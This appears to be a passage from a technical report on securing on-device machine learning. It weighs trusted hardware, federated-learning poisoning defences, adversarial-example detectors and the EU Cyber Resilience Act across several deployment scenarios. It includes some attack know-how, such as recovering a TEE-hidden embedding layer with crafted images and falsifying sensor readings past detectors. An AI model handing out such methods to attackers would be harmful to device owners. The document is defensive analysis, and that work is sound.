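The nRF54L15 and similar chips include TrustZone, so a developer who has already chosen one pays nothing extra for the hardware. A separate security chip adds a part to every device. If each chip costs 50 cents, the chips for ten thousand meters cost $5,000, and the developer also has to redesign the circuit board.

Managing the keys takes continuing effort. If the manufacturer loses the private key it uses to sign firmware, it can't update any device that uses secure boot. If someone steals the key, every device in the fleet will accept firmware the thief signs. Sen and Dasgupta warn that a compromised update server can spread malicious code widely. Secure boot prevents this only if the signing key is kept off that server.

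Attestation also needs an up-to-date list of approved hashes. A fleet with four hardware models and five firmware versions in use needs 20 hashes, and if one is missing, the verifier rejects uncompromised devices.

Security software for one vendor's hardware rarely works unchanged on another's. For example, a developer has to package the same model differently for SGX and SEV. Some systems that create extra protected areas on larger Arm processors need a memory management unit or several cores, and many microcontrollers have neither. Microcontrollers also differ from one another. Kiri and colleagues rely on a memory-transfer controller that enforces the boundary between the secure and non-secure worlds, because an attacker could otherwise use memory transfers to bypass that boundary.

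A software update can't add TrustZone to a chip built without it. Some older devices support secure boot, but the manufacturer never turned it on. Turning it on later usually means writing to memory that can only be written once, and a mistake can leave the device unable to start. A gateway can run the stronger protections and restrict what old sensors may connect to, but it can't prove what software those sensors are running. Replacing ten thousand water meters at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, so most owners will probably wait until the meters need replacing anyway.

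## Can trusted hardware make the other defences stronger?

An attacker who controls a device can undermine the other defences by searching the shared model for weaknesses, sending false updates or switching off the detector. Trusted hardware can make each of these attacks harder, but it helps some defences far more than others.

### Hiding part of the gradient

In federated learning, every client holds a copy of the shared model. The owner of one client can run PGD on that copy to make adversarial examples that work against all the others, for example as stickers on road signs. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) describes Pelta, a system designed to prevent this. Pelta keeps the model's first layers in a TEE, so that PGD can't compute the whole gradient.

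Let $z$ be the output of the hidden layers for a picture $x$. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD needs is

$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_z L .$$

The attacker can use the visible layers to compute $\nabla_z L$, which shows how to change $z$ to increase the loss. To turn that into pixel changes, the attacker also needs $\partial z/\partial x$, which stays in the TEE with the hidden weights.

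Queyrut and colleagues tested Pelta on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that each model classified correctly without an attack. The table shows accuracy first without the shield and then with it, at the usual attack strength of 8/255. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Model | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, a large transformer | 1.2% → 99.2% | 0.0% → 90.6% |
| ViT-B/16, a smaller one | 0.0% → 96.2% | 0.0% → 88.9% |
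| ResNet-56, a convolutional network | 0.0% → 81.3% | 0.0% → 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3, a large convolutional network | 0.0% → 74.1% | 0.0% → 57.3% |

The shield needs an estimated 12.0 MB of TEE memory for ViT-B/16, 15.2 MB for ViT-L/16 and only 65 KB for BiT. Queyrut and colleagues say typical TrustZone devices have room for this. They simulated the shield by withholding the hidden values from the attack program, so they did not measure any delay. They expect each switch into or out of the TEE to take between microseconds and a few milliseconds.

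The attack in these tests was weak. It replaced the missing part of the gradient with random weights that enlarged $\nabla_z L$ to the size of the picture. Queyrut and colleagues mention two better options, taking the first layers from a public model or training a replacement for them, but they did not test either.

For the two transformers, an attacker may not even need a replacement. The hidden part cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes

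$$z_i = E\,x_i + p_i$$

for each patch $x_i$, where $E$ is a matrix and $p_i$ a fixed offset for the patch's position. The visible layers need $z_i$ as their input, so the TEE has to pass it to ordinary memory, where the attacker can read it. A blank picture reveals all the offsets. After that, a patch with a single non-zero value reveals one column of $E$. A colour patch has 768 values and a 224 by 224 picture holds 196 patches, so five pictures would be enough to recover the hidden part and run ordinary PGD again. Pelta would have to hide some nonlinear layers as well, which takes more memory.

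Even that would not stop an attacker who builds a substitute model. When Zhang and colleagues tested split models with the first four layers hidden, an attacker who filled in those layers from a public model got a copy almost as accurate as the original. They did not test adversarial examples, but Huckelberry and colleagues produced effective ones using less faithful substitutes. A federated client also has suitable training data and can query its own copy of the model as often as it likes. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that Pelta offers no defence against black-box attacks. Pelta may delay an attacker, but it can't replace adversarial training.

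### Proofs that a microcontroller trained on its own data

Hardware does more against poisoning, because the server can require evidence of how a client produced its update. Proofs of execution, described in the previous section, show that an approved function ran from start to finish. In their original form, these proofs suit only functions that need no outside input or stored data. Federated training needs both, since it starts from the server's weights and uses readings collected over days.

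Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, extended the idea in a system called SLAPP, which uses TrustZone-M:

1. The server sends a signed request that names the function $F$, its input $I$ (such as the current weights) and a counter $c$ that rises with every request.
2. Code in the secure world checks the signature and the counter, switches off interrupts and calculates a hash $h$ of the program memory and the request.
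3. The function runs in the normal world. Before it uses the stored readings, the secure world compares their hash with the one it saved after the last approved run.
4. If the function changes the readings, the secure world saves the new hash.
5. The secure world signs the result $O$ together with $h$:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\big(sk,\, H(h, O)\big).$$

The server first has the device empty its data set, then requests readings one at a time, and then requests training. If malware changes a stored reading, the training step fails. If it changes the trained weights, the signature no longer matches.

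Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes tested this on a board with a 110 MHz processor and 256 KB of working memory. The board recorded electricity use every hour for five days and then trained a network with eight neurons to predict the next hour.

| Step | How often | Total time | Time for the function itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the data set | once | 682 ms | 8 ms |
| Take and store a reading | every hour | 682 ms | 8 ms |
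| Train on 120 readings | once per round | 3,756 ms | 3,067 ms |

Hashing the 256 KB of program memory accounts for most of the difference. They report an overhead of about 1% or less, but their baseline also checks requests and signs results. Compared with an unprotected device, training takes about 22% longer and a reading takes more than 80 times as long.

This hardly matters for hourly readings. The device spends about 16 seconds a day on them. At the nRF54L15's 8 milliwatts, that would use about 2% of a typical coin cell per year, not counting the radio. The same cell would last less than a week with one reading per second. The server also has to request each reading, so a sensor can't sleep through the day and send its proofs in the evening.

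The secure world needs only 4.7 KB of working memory and 17.4 KB of storage. The times above are for a secret key shared with the server. Public-key signatures raise the time for a simple function from 0.67 seconds to about one second, and quantum-resistant signatures raise it to about 20 seconds. With interrupts off, the chip can't react to anything else during the three seconds of training. Developers can avoid this by locking the relevant memory instead, though SLAPP's prototype doesn't.

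Unlike robust aggregation, SLAPP needs no honest majority and doesn't penalise honest devices with unusual data. For example, the only fan monitor in a fleet of pump monitors can prove its update as easily as the others can.

### Faked scenes and false labels

A valid proof doesn't mean the readings are true. Someone can hold a lighter to a temperature sensor or play the sound of a failing bearing to a microphone, and the device will correctly record the result and train on it. In the electricity test, the meter was a separate module connected to the board, so an attacker could also replace it with one that sends invented readings. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes exclude such attacks and suggest adding robust aggregation to defend against them.

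Combining proofs with a median or a trimmed mean makes sense because an attacker has to visit each device to fake a scene. If ten thousand water meters share a software flaw and don't have to supply proofs, a remote attacker could poison all of them. Requiring proofs would force the attacker to tamper with the meters one by one, probably reaching too few to defeat the median or trimmed mean.

A proof of execution also can't show that a person labelled the data correctly. The electricity network needs no labels, because the next reading is the correct answer, but an inspection camera usually needs a person to mark which parts are defective.

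### Checking training on larger devices

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a system for more powerful clients. A recorder in the TEE logs the order of the training program's steps and any changes to important values, such as weights, gradients and the learning rate. The server compares the signed log with the expected course of training and discards the client's update if they differ.

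On a Raspberry Pi 5, recording slowed training by 9 to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%. Each log was at most 119 KB, and the server checked it in under 7 milliseconds. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, a backdoor attack succeeded 38.5% of the time with plain averaging, 99.9% with Krum, 28.3% with FLTrust and 0% with Sentinel.

That zero is less impressive than it looks, because the attackers either diverted the program to a malicious training step or swapped the finished update, and Sentinel records both kinds of change. Sentinel locks the data when training begins but, unlike SLAPP, doesn't trace them back to the sensor, so malware that plants false examples beforehand could go unnoticed. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) likewise says that secure execution in general hinders clients from manipulating the model but doesn't prevent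 data poisoning.

Such checks also expose free riders, clients that want the shared model but skip training or train for fewer rounds than agreed. *Emerging Paradigms for Securing Federated Learning Systems* (2025) notes that trusted counters in a TEE can reveal this.

### Private training and aggregation

Other systems use TEEs to hide updates from curious clients and servers. PPFL (Privacy-preserving Federated Learning) trains the model inside each client's TEE and averages the updates inside another TEE on the server. A whole network rarely fits in TrustZone, so PPFL trains one layer at a time with a temporary output layer, much as FedProphet trains its modules. Finished layers run outside the TEE.

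On the HiKey 960 board from the previous section, using the TEE increased processor time by up to 15%, memory by up to 18% and energy by up to 21%. But those increases are relative to layer-by-layer training outside a TEE, which is already slow because the finished layers have to run again for each new one. Training every layer for one round took 2.4 times as long as an ordinary round for a small digit classifier, and 7.6 times as long for a nine-layer image network. PPFL can recover some of this time by stopping training early when the first few layers are accurate enough.

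In return, attackers could no longer reconstruct training pictures from the updates. When they guessed that an example had been in the training data, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 77 to 87% in ordinary federated learning.

*Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) criticises PPFL for changing the training process and using the TEE constantly. Its alternative, GradSec, also hides gradients in TrustZone, and according to Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, it slows training much less.

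An enclave, a TEE that isolates one program on a server, also removes the conflict between secure and robust aggregation. Clients encrypt their updates so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave decrypts the updates, applies a rule such as the median and releases only the result. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* cites a system that runs Krum this way.

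The extra time on the server is small. In PPFL, aggregating all the layers of one network took about three seconds in the enclave, while each client trained for about four hours. However, the updates stay private only while the enclave is secure, and the attacks on server memory described in the previous section would expose them.

### Fake clients

Attestation is most useful against fake clients with no physical device behind them. Suppose an attacker wants to control 20% of the clients in a system with 10,000 honest meters. If anyone can register, a script can create the 2,500 fake clients needed. If each client must sign with a key from a genuine chip, the attacker has to take over installed meters or buy 2,500 more, which would cost $62,500 at $25 each. The server must also accept each key only once per round, or the attacker could use one extracted key for thousands of fake clients.

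Attestation protects much less against genuine devices that an attacker controls, as an experiment from December 2025 shows. *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* combines three defences in an intrusion detector for industrial networks. Each device attests its software before every training round, using a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and records which software has started. The gateway then uses a method called SHAP to estimate how strongly each device's model relies on each input feature, and discards updates that differ too much from a reference. The devices also train on adversarial examples.

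The table shows accuracy for each defence alone and for all three together. In the poisoning test, 30% of clients trained on false labels.

| Test | No defence | Attestation | Feature check | Adversarial training | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.2% | 94.3% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Poisoning | 67.8% | 68.1% | 91.4% | 72.3% | 93.2% |
| Adversarial examples | 71.2% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 87.6% | 89.3% |

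Attestation alone raised accuracy under poisoning by 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs. The poisoned clients had genuine keys and could run approved software on false labels, so attestation had nothing to detect. It should help more against fake clients, which the table doesn't cover.

The TPM was also a software emulator, so the system's hardware protection has not been tested on a physical chip. The reported 0.4 seconds per round for attestation comes from the emulator, and the paper estimates that a real chip would add 5 to 15 milliseconds per device. The equipment includes a Raspberry Pi 4 as the edge device, but the tests involved 100 to 1,000 clients, most of which must have been simulated. The paper also says rounds will take under 30 seconds with 10,000 devices, although a round with 1,000 took 127 seconds.

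The system's trust scores could quarantine honest devices in a mixed fleet. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a device whose score falls below 0.6 goes into quarantine until it passes five attestations in a row. A failed attestation or a discarded update halves the score, so a single incident quarantines even a device with a perfect record. When each client held only one class of data, the feature check wrongly discarded 8.2% of honest updates. In a fleet of 100 honest devices, that rate would send about eight into quarantine in the first round.

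### Detectors that malware can't silence

Malware on a device can switch off a detector, report a low score or resend an old result. Isolating the detector in a TEE prevents malware from changing the detector's code or threshold. If the detector also runs under a system like SLAPP, the server gets a signed score for each request. A forged score fails the signature check, and an old one has the wrong counter. Malware can still prevent the detector from running, but then the signed score doesn't arrive and the server can raise an alarm.

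SLAPP works with any function that fits on the chip, though Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes did not test it on a detector. It could also protect a detector's stored data, such as the average of the last 100 confidence values, but it would not stop an attacker from slowly shifting that average with real inputs.

The detector has to read the sensor directly. If it gets its pictures from ordinary software, malware can send it a clean picture and send the model a different one. Reading the sensor directly requires putting the camera driver in the protected code, which makes that code larger and more likely to contain a flaw.

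A proof takes about two thirds of a second on SLAPP's board, which is acceptable for a water meter that makes one prediction a day. A camera that checks a picture every second would have hardly any time left for the model. Requesting proofs only now and then doesn't solve this, because the malware sees each request and can let the detector run properly only for that picture.

For fast devices, a better design is to give the secure world control of the output. TrustZone-M can reserve one of the chip's pins for secure code, so a door lock would open only after the isolated detector had approved the picture. This design needs no server or signature. Judging by Kiri and colleagues' measurements, the isolation itself would add only about a millisecond per prediction.

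An adversarial patch that keeps the score below the threshold still gets past an isolated detector, and the device will sign the low score.

### When only some devices have the hardware

Most fleets contain devices of different ages, which affects each combination differently. An isolated detector protects its own device regardless of the hardware on the others. Pelta needs every device to have a TEE, because an attacker can take the shared model from one that doesn't and run PGD on that copy. PPFL leaves out clients whose TEE is too small for the layer being trained, so the model learns nothing from their data.

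An operator who requires proofs or attestation must decide what to do with devices that can't provide them. *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* proposes that gateways attest on behalf of older devices. This verifies the gateway's software but not the sensor's, so poisoned readings from an old sensor would still arrive through an approved gateway.

Excluding the old devices is safest against attackers, but it may make the model worse. If all the fan monitors are old, the model will never learn about fans. Treating old and new devices equally is risky. If 6,000 of 10,000 meters are old and share a flaw, an attacker who exploits it controls 60% of the clients, and the median fails even though the other 4,000 meters can prove their updates.

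The operator can instead aggregate the two groups separately and limit the influence of the unproven one:

$$g = (1-\lambda)\,g_{\text{proven}} + \lambda\,g_{\text{unproven}} .$$

If the server also shrinks every unproven update to a length of at most $\tau$, the old meters can contribute at most $\lambda\tau$ to the combined update in a round, even if an attacker controls all of them. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\tau = 2$, this limit is 0.4. However, honest old meters count for only 20% of the result although they make up 60% of the fleet. An attacker can also still push in the same direction every round.

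To limit this drift, the server can use updates from the proven devices as the trusted reference that FLTrust needs, and reject unproven updates that point the other way. The operator then doesn't have to collect clean data on the server. This works well only if the new devices see the same kinds of data as the old ones, so an operator who replaces devices gradually should spread the new ones across all sites and machine types.

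## Which defences suit which deployments?

Designers matching defences to a deployment have almost no field measurements to work from. In August 2026, Alsaidlani and colleagues published a review of 50 studies on attacks and defences in industrial IoT. Of the 35 that covered defences, none measured a defence on a specific class of small hardware, such as the Arm Cortex-M processors used in many microcontrollers. The review's tables of defences list memory use for one method (under 140 MB, a limit more than 500 times the nRF54L15 chip's memory), energy use for one (21% less than a baseline) and some figure for delay for three.

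The attacks were often unrealistic too. Of the 28 attack studies, 14 considered only white-box attackers, six only black-box, five only gray-box, and three a combination. A white-box attack produced the most dramatic result, a fall in accuracy from 98.7% to 0.03%. Alsaidlani and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that an attacker can see the network traffic and an intrusion detector's output, but not the detector's gradients.

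Adversarial training improved accuracy under attack by 4 to 15%, while detectors often scored above 99%. But the studies used different attacks, and one detector's score fell from 98.1% to 43.6% on artificially generated attack traffic. In *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things*, Singhal and Kumar (2026) similarly conclude from 150 studies that high benchmark scores alone don't show that a defence works in operation. For now, designers have to combine measurements from single devices with their own calculations.

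### A battery sensor that rarely gets updates

Suppose a sensor records one second of a motor's sound every hour and has to last ten years on a coin cell. The most likely attacker is someone who takes a sensor home and extracts its model and keys. An attack that fools the sensor with a crafted sound is less likely, because a saboteur who can reach the motor has easier ways to stop it.

Energy and upkeep are the tightest constraints. A coin cell holds about 2,500 joules, enough for 0.68 joules a day for about ten years. The shares in the table are approximate because they combine measurements from different chips. They are based on the assumptions that classifying a recording uses as much energy as Lamaakal and colleagues' spoken-command baseline and that each recording takes up 16 KB.

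| Daily use | Energy | Share of allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping, at 2 microwatts | 0.17 J | 25% |
| 24 predictions | 0.14 J | 21% |
| Feature squeezing, two extra runs per prediction | 0.29 J | 42% |
| A signed proof for each hourly reading | 0.13 J | 19% |
| Sending 24 recordings to a gateway at 250 kbit/s | 0.15 J | 22% |
| Adversarially trained weights, same model size | none | 0% |

Adversarial training on a server suits this sensor because it uses no extra energy on the device. Alsaidlani and colleagues also consider it a good fit for machine monitoring, where the sensor's physical range limits what an attacker can change. Secure boot and a separate key for each sensor also suit this deployment.

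Running feature squeezing on the sensor would leave only 0.08 joules a day for the radio and everything else. Any detector there would also need a threshold that stays valid for ten years while the motor ages. Sending the recording to a gateway takes about as much energy as classifying it on the sensor, so the gateway is the better place for both the model and the detector, and the owner can update them there.

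Federated training doesn't fit in the sensor's memory, and hourly proofs are worthwhile only if the readings are used for training.

### A networked camera

The Mirai botnet took over cameras and video recorders by trying factory-set passwords, without having to fool a neural network. To resist this kind of attacker, a camera needs a unique password, secure boot and signed updates, all of which a mains-powered device can easily support.

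An attacker may instead hold a printed patch in front of the lens. The camera has enough energy to run a detector, but its owner may not have enough staff to check false alarms. An alarm should therefore trigger an automatic response, such as taking a second picture or asking for a door code. On a camera with a GPU, Zhong and colleagues' patch detector is a reasonable choice if its alarms lead only to such responses. The developer should also include patches in adversarial training.

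Alsaidlani and colleagues put fixed filters, modelled on the first stage of human vision, in front of the network. On pictures from a conveyor belt, PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 97% to 0%. With the filters, accuracy fell from 94% to 50% at the same strength, and to 27% at $\varepsilon = 0.02$. The usual test strength is higher still, at 8/255 (about 0.03), so the filters can't replace adversarial training.

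Query monitors and limits on the number of predictions don't suit a camera that classifies many similar pictures.

### An industrial control line with a gateway

The most serious attacker here is already inside the plant's network and knows the process. In one experiment in Alsaidlani and colleagues' review, a real Siemens controller ran a simulated water-tank process, and an intrusion detector scored 99.4% on unaltered traffic. The researchers then trained a substitute detector and used it to alter malicious packets while keeping them harmful and valid under the protocol.

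The detector missed all the altered packets that scouted the network, 81% of those that misused control functions and 21% of those that injected false data. The attacks shut down the controller and made water levels surge. Protocol rules limited the attacker, but much more for some attacks than for others.

In another study, an attacking program learned by trial and error to send false sensor readings. A rule-based detector caught all of them at first and none after about 600 training episodes. Such an attacker would set off many alarms while learning, so staff who investigate early alarms have a chance to stop it.

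Worst-case delay is the tightest constraint. One graph-based detector in the review takes 20 to 21 seconds per prediction. That may be fast enough to find an intruder who has been in the network for weeks, but it is too slow to stop a robot arm. Another detector, RADIANT, uses three autoencoders and had false-alarm rates of 1.2% and 1.4% in tests with two black-box attack methods. At one check per second, even the lower rate would produce more than 1,000 false alarms a day.

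Simple consistency checks on the gateway are a better first choice. They are fast, and to evade them an attacker has to falsify several readings to match the physics of the process. The readings must come from independent sensors. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, hid its activity by replaying recordings of normal operation, which would have passed a check that relied on them alone.

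The gateway also needs secure boot and attestation to protect these checks. When a check fails, the line should slow down before it stops.

### Medical wearables whose data must stay local

For a wristband that checks for irregular heartbeats, the most likely attacker wants the patients' data and may have broken into the server that trains the shared model. Another attacker may control some patients' phones and use them to poison the model.

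Federated learning suits heart-monitoring bands because the raw readings stay with the patient. The patient's phone should be the client, since it has far more memory and energy than the band. Secure aggregation with a limit on the length of each update suits these patients better than the median or Krum, which may discard the updates of people with rare heart rhythms.

Energy is the band's tightest constraint. BioTrain, the system for adapting models to body signals, draws less than 50 milliwatts. Assuming the band has a 100 milliampere-hour battery at 3.7 volts, which holds about 1,330 joules, ten minutes of adaptation would use at most 30 joules, or about 2% of the charge. With PGD-10, the same training would use up to 25%. The developer should therefore do the adversarial training beforehand on the server, using data from volunteers, and check that later adaptation doesn't undo it.

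The published results for medical devices are hard to apply to a wristband. One detector in Alsaidlani and colleagues' tables reached 99.56% on intensive-care data but was weaker on data with few features, which a wristband is likely to produce. A federated detector with encryption had a 2.7% false-alarm rate on industrial data. At that rate, a band that checks the heartbeat once a minute would raise 39 false alarms a day. The detector also relies on a fixed network layout, but phones constantly join and leave.

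### A mixed fleet with many old devices

The most likely attacker exploits a known flaw in outdated firmware that thousands of devices share. Maintenance is the tightest constraint, and the owner can't add trusted hardware to most old devices.

The gateways therefore have to provide most of the defence. They can run the detectors, block unexpected connections and limit how much the old devices influence training. New devices can use the stronger hardware protections from the start.

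The table compares the four families across all these settings.

| Family | Attack it stops | Cost on the device | Cost on the server or gateway | Upkeep | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | altered inputs similar to those used in training | none if the model stays the same size, but more ordinary errors | up to 11 times ordinary training with PGD-10 | repeat at every retraining, and retest the 8-bit model | devices that receive a finished model from a server |
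| Detectors | unusual inputs, mainly from attackers who don't know the detector | from one comparison to several extra runs of the model | low for consistency checks, higher for a second network | thresholds and false alarms | gateways with several sensors to compare and a safe automatic response |
| Federated defences | poisoned updates from a minority of clients | local training and radio traffic | from about the same as averaging to much more | client registration and monitoring | phones or gateways whose data can't leave |
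| Trusted hardware | altered software, fake clients and theft of the model from memory | almost none for secure boot, under a second to several seconds for a signed proof | checking signatures | keys and lists of approved software | new devices in places the owner can't watch |

### Choosing defences for 10,000 devices

Suppose a property company has 6,000 old sensors that can't receive updates, 3,000 new sensors with TrustZone, 800 cameras and 200 gateways. Each sensor sends its gateway one reading an hour, and each camera classifies one picture a second. On average, each gateway serves 30 old sensors, 15 new ones and four cameras. The working times and prices below are also assumed.

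The company starts with training. It is allowed to collect sensor readings centrally but not its tenants' pictures, so it trains the camera model on staged scenes filmed in its own offices. This means it doesn't need federated learning, so no client can send it a poisoned update. Attackers could still poison the training data through the old sensors, so the company trains mainly on readings from the new ones.

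It retrains one sensor model and one camera model every month with PGD. If each run takes two GPU-hours, as it does for ResNet-18, the retraining takes 48 GPU-hours a year and costs $144 at $3 an hour. The new sensors and the cameras receive the updated models, and the gateways classify the old sensors' readings.

False alarms require more planning. The 9,000 sensors send 216,000 readings a day. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 2,160 of them, and at five minutes each, checking them would take 180 hours of work a day. The company can spare four hours, enough for 48 alarms. It therefore adds a second check at the gateway, which must confirm no more than 48 of the 2,160 false alarms, or 2.2%.

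This second check compares each reading with those of neighbouring sensors. It should use only the 15 new sensors as the reference. If it took the median of all 45, an attacker who controlled the 30 old sensors could decide what counts as normal.

The cameras classify 69 million pictures a day, so people can't review their alarms at all, and every response has to be automatic.

The 4,000 newer devices use secure boot and attestation. The gateways allow the old sensors to send only readings. The company replaces 600 of these sensors a year, spread over all its buildings.

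| Yearly upkeep | Calculation (assumed figures) | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Checking alarms | 4 hours a day | 1,460 |
| Retesting models and setting thresholds | 16 hours a month | 192 |
| Keys, approved software and failed attestations | 4 hours a week | 208 |
| Replacing old sensors | 600 at half an hour each | 300 |
| Total | | 2,160 |

This is about 1.3 full-time jobs at 1,700 working hours a year, and it costs $108,000 at $50 an hour. The $144 for adversarial training is negligible by comparison. These figures depend heavily on the second check. If it confirmed 5% of the false alarms instead of 2.2%, staff would have to handle 108 a day, and the total would rise to almost 4,000 hours a year.

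Under this plan, an attacker can still falsify the old sensors' readings by amounts too small for the gateway to detect. Replacing all the old sensors at 600 a year will take ten years, so the company should start with the buildings where a false reading would do the most harm.

### When one defence weakens another

Retraining a model changes the scores its detector calculates, so the old threshold may no longer give the intended false-alarm rate. To measure a 1% rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, a developer needs about 38,000 independent clean inputs. The 3,000 new sensors in the example produce that many in about 13 hours, but a single sensor would need more than four years. The company can therefore set an accurate threshold for each type of sensor, but not for each sensor.

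The developer should deliver the model and its threshold in one signed package, because a device that receives them separately will run the new model with the old threshold for a while. The list of approved software has to include the new package before the first device installs it, or attestation will reject updated devices.

Larger models often withstand attacks better, but they may not fit in the TEE's memory. On the HiKey 960 board that Mo and colleagues used, a network could take up to 14 MB of secure memory. ResNet-18's weights would need about 11 MB at 8 bits each, leaving about 3 MB for activations. Doubling the channels in each layer would roughly quadruple the weights, to about 45 MB.

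If a model is too large to fit in the device's trusted execution environment (TEE), the developer would have to leave part of it exposed outside the TEE, so robust distillation into a smaller model is the better first attempt.

Adversarial training can also interfere with proving who owns a model. To watermark a model, its owner trains it to give secret answers to a set of unusual pictures, such as traffic signs for a model that classifies animals and vehicles. If a competitor's model gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. The model has to memorise these exceptions, and adversarial training can make this harder because it pushes the model to give the same answer for similar inputs.

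Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained over 1,000 models to study combinations of defences. They counted a conflict if, for example, ordinary or robust accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, or watermark accuracy by more than 30. Several combinations failed, and changing the settings produced no good compromise. Redesigning the ownership check resolved its conflict with differentially private training, which adds noise to protect individual records, but not its conflict with adversarial training. A company that wants a model to be both watermarked and robust should test the finished model for both.

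Alsaidlani and colleagues point out that readings falsified during operation can also enter the next training set and poison the new model. Excluding every reading a detector flagged from training would reduce this risk, but it would also remove rare genuine faults, which are the examples a monitoring model most needs. A person should therefore review flagged readings before the company deletes them or uses them for training.

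### What EU law requires of manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected hardware and software sold in the EU, came into force in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026, and the main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (2026).

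A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident has to send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, and within one month for a severe incident.

From December 2027, manufacturers also have to assess a product's security risks and take them into account from design to maintenance. They may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and default settings must be secure unless a business customer agrees otherwise, according to Danish Standards' *essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025). Manufacturers also have to deal with newly found vulnerabilities during a product's support period, normally at least five years.

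In practice, these rules favour signed updates, secure boot and unique passwords over defences built into the model. Manufacturers will find it hard to meet their duty to handle vulnerabilities if a sensor can never receive an update. The reporting deadlines also give manufacturers a reason to keep logs that help them investigate an attack quickly.

The Act doesn't require adversarial training, but its definitions may cover some attacks on models. The legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability counts as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". A printed patch that reliably opens a smart lock would probably meet that test, but a perturbation that works only in a digital file might not. A manufacturer that finds such a patch in its own tests would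 then have to fix the weakness before selling the lock.

Products that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act must meet its requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy only the cybersecurity requirements, so adversarial training is more likely to matter legally for these products than for an ordinary vibration sensor.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers ordinary fitness bands but not wristbands that are legally medical devices, because the EU regulates those separately.

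The Act changes less for old fleets. Its main obligations apply to products already on the market before 11 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date, although the reporting duty covers them either way. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the product's intended purpose. Routine retraining for the same task probably doesn't count, but adding face recognition to a camera that only counted people probably would.

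Manufacturers still lack detailed rules for many product types. The first supporting standard appeared on 18 November 2026 and sets out general principles, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. More than 30 standards are in preparation, including some with detailed requirements for particular products. The property company in the example can already require secure boot, signed updates and a long support period in its contracts for replacement sensors.
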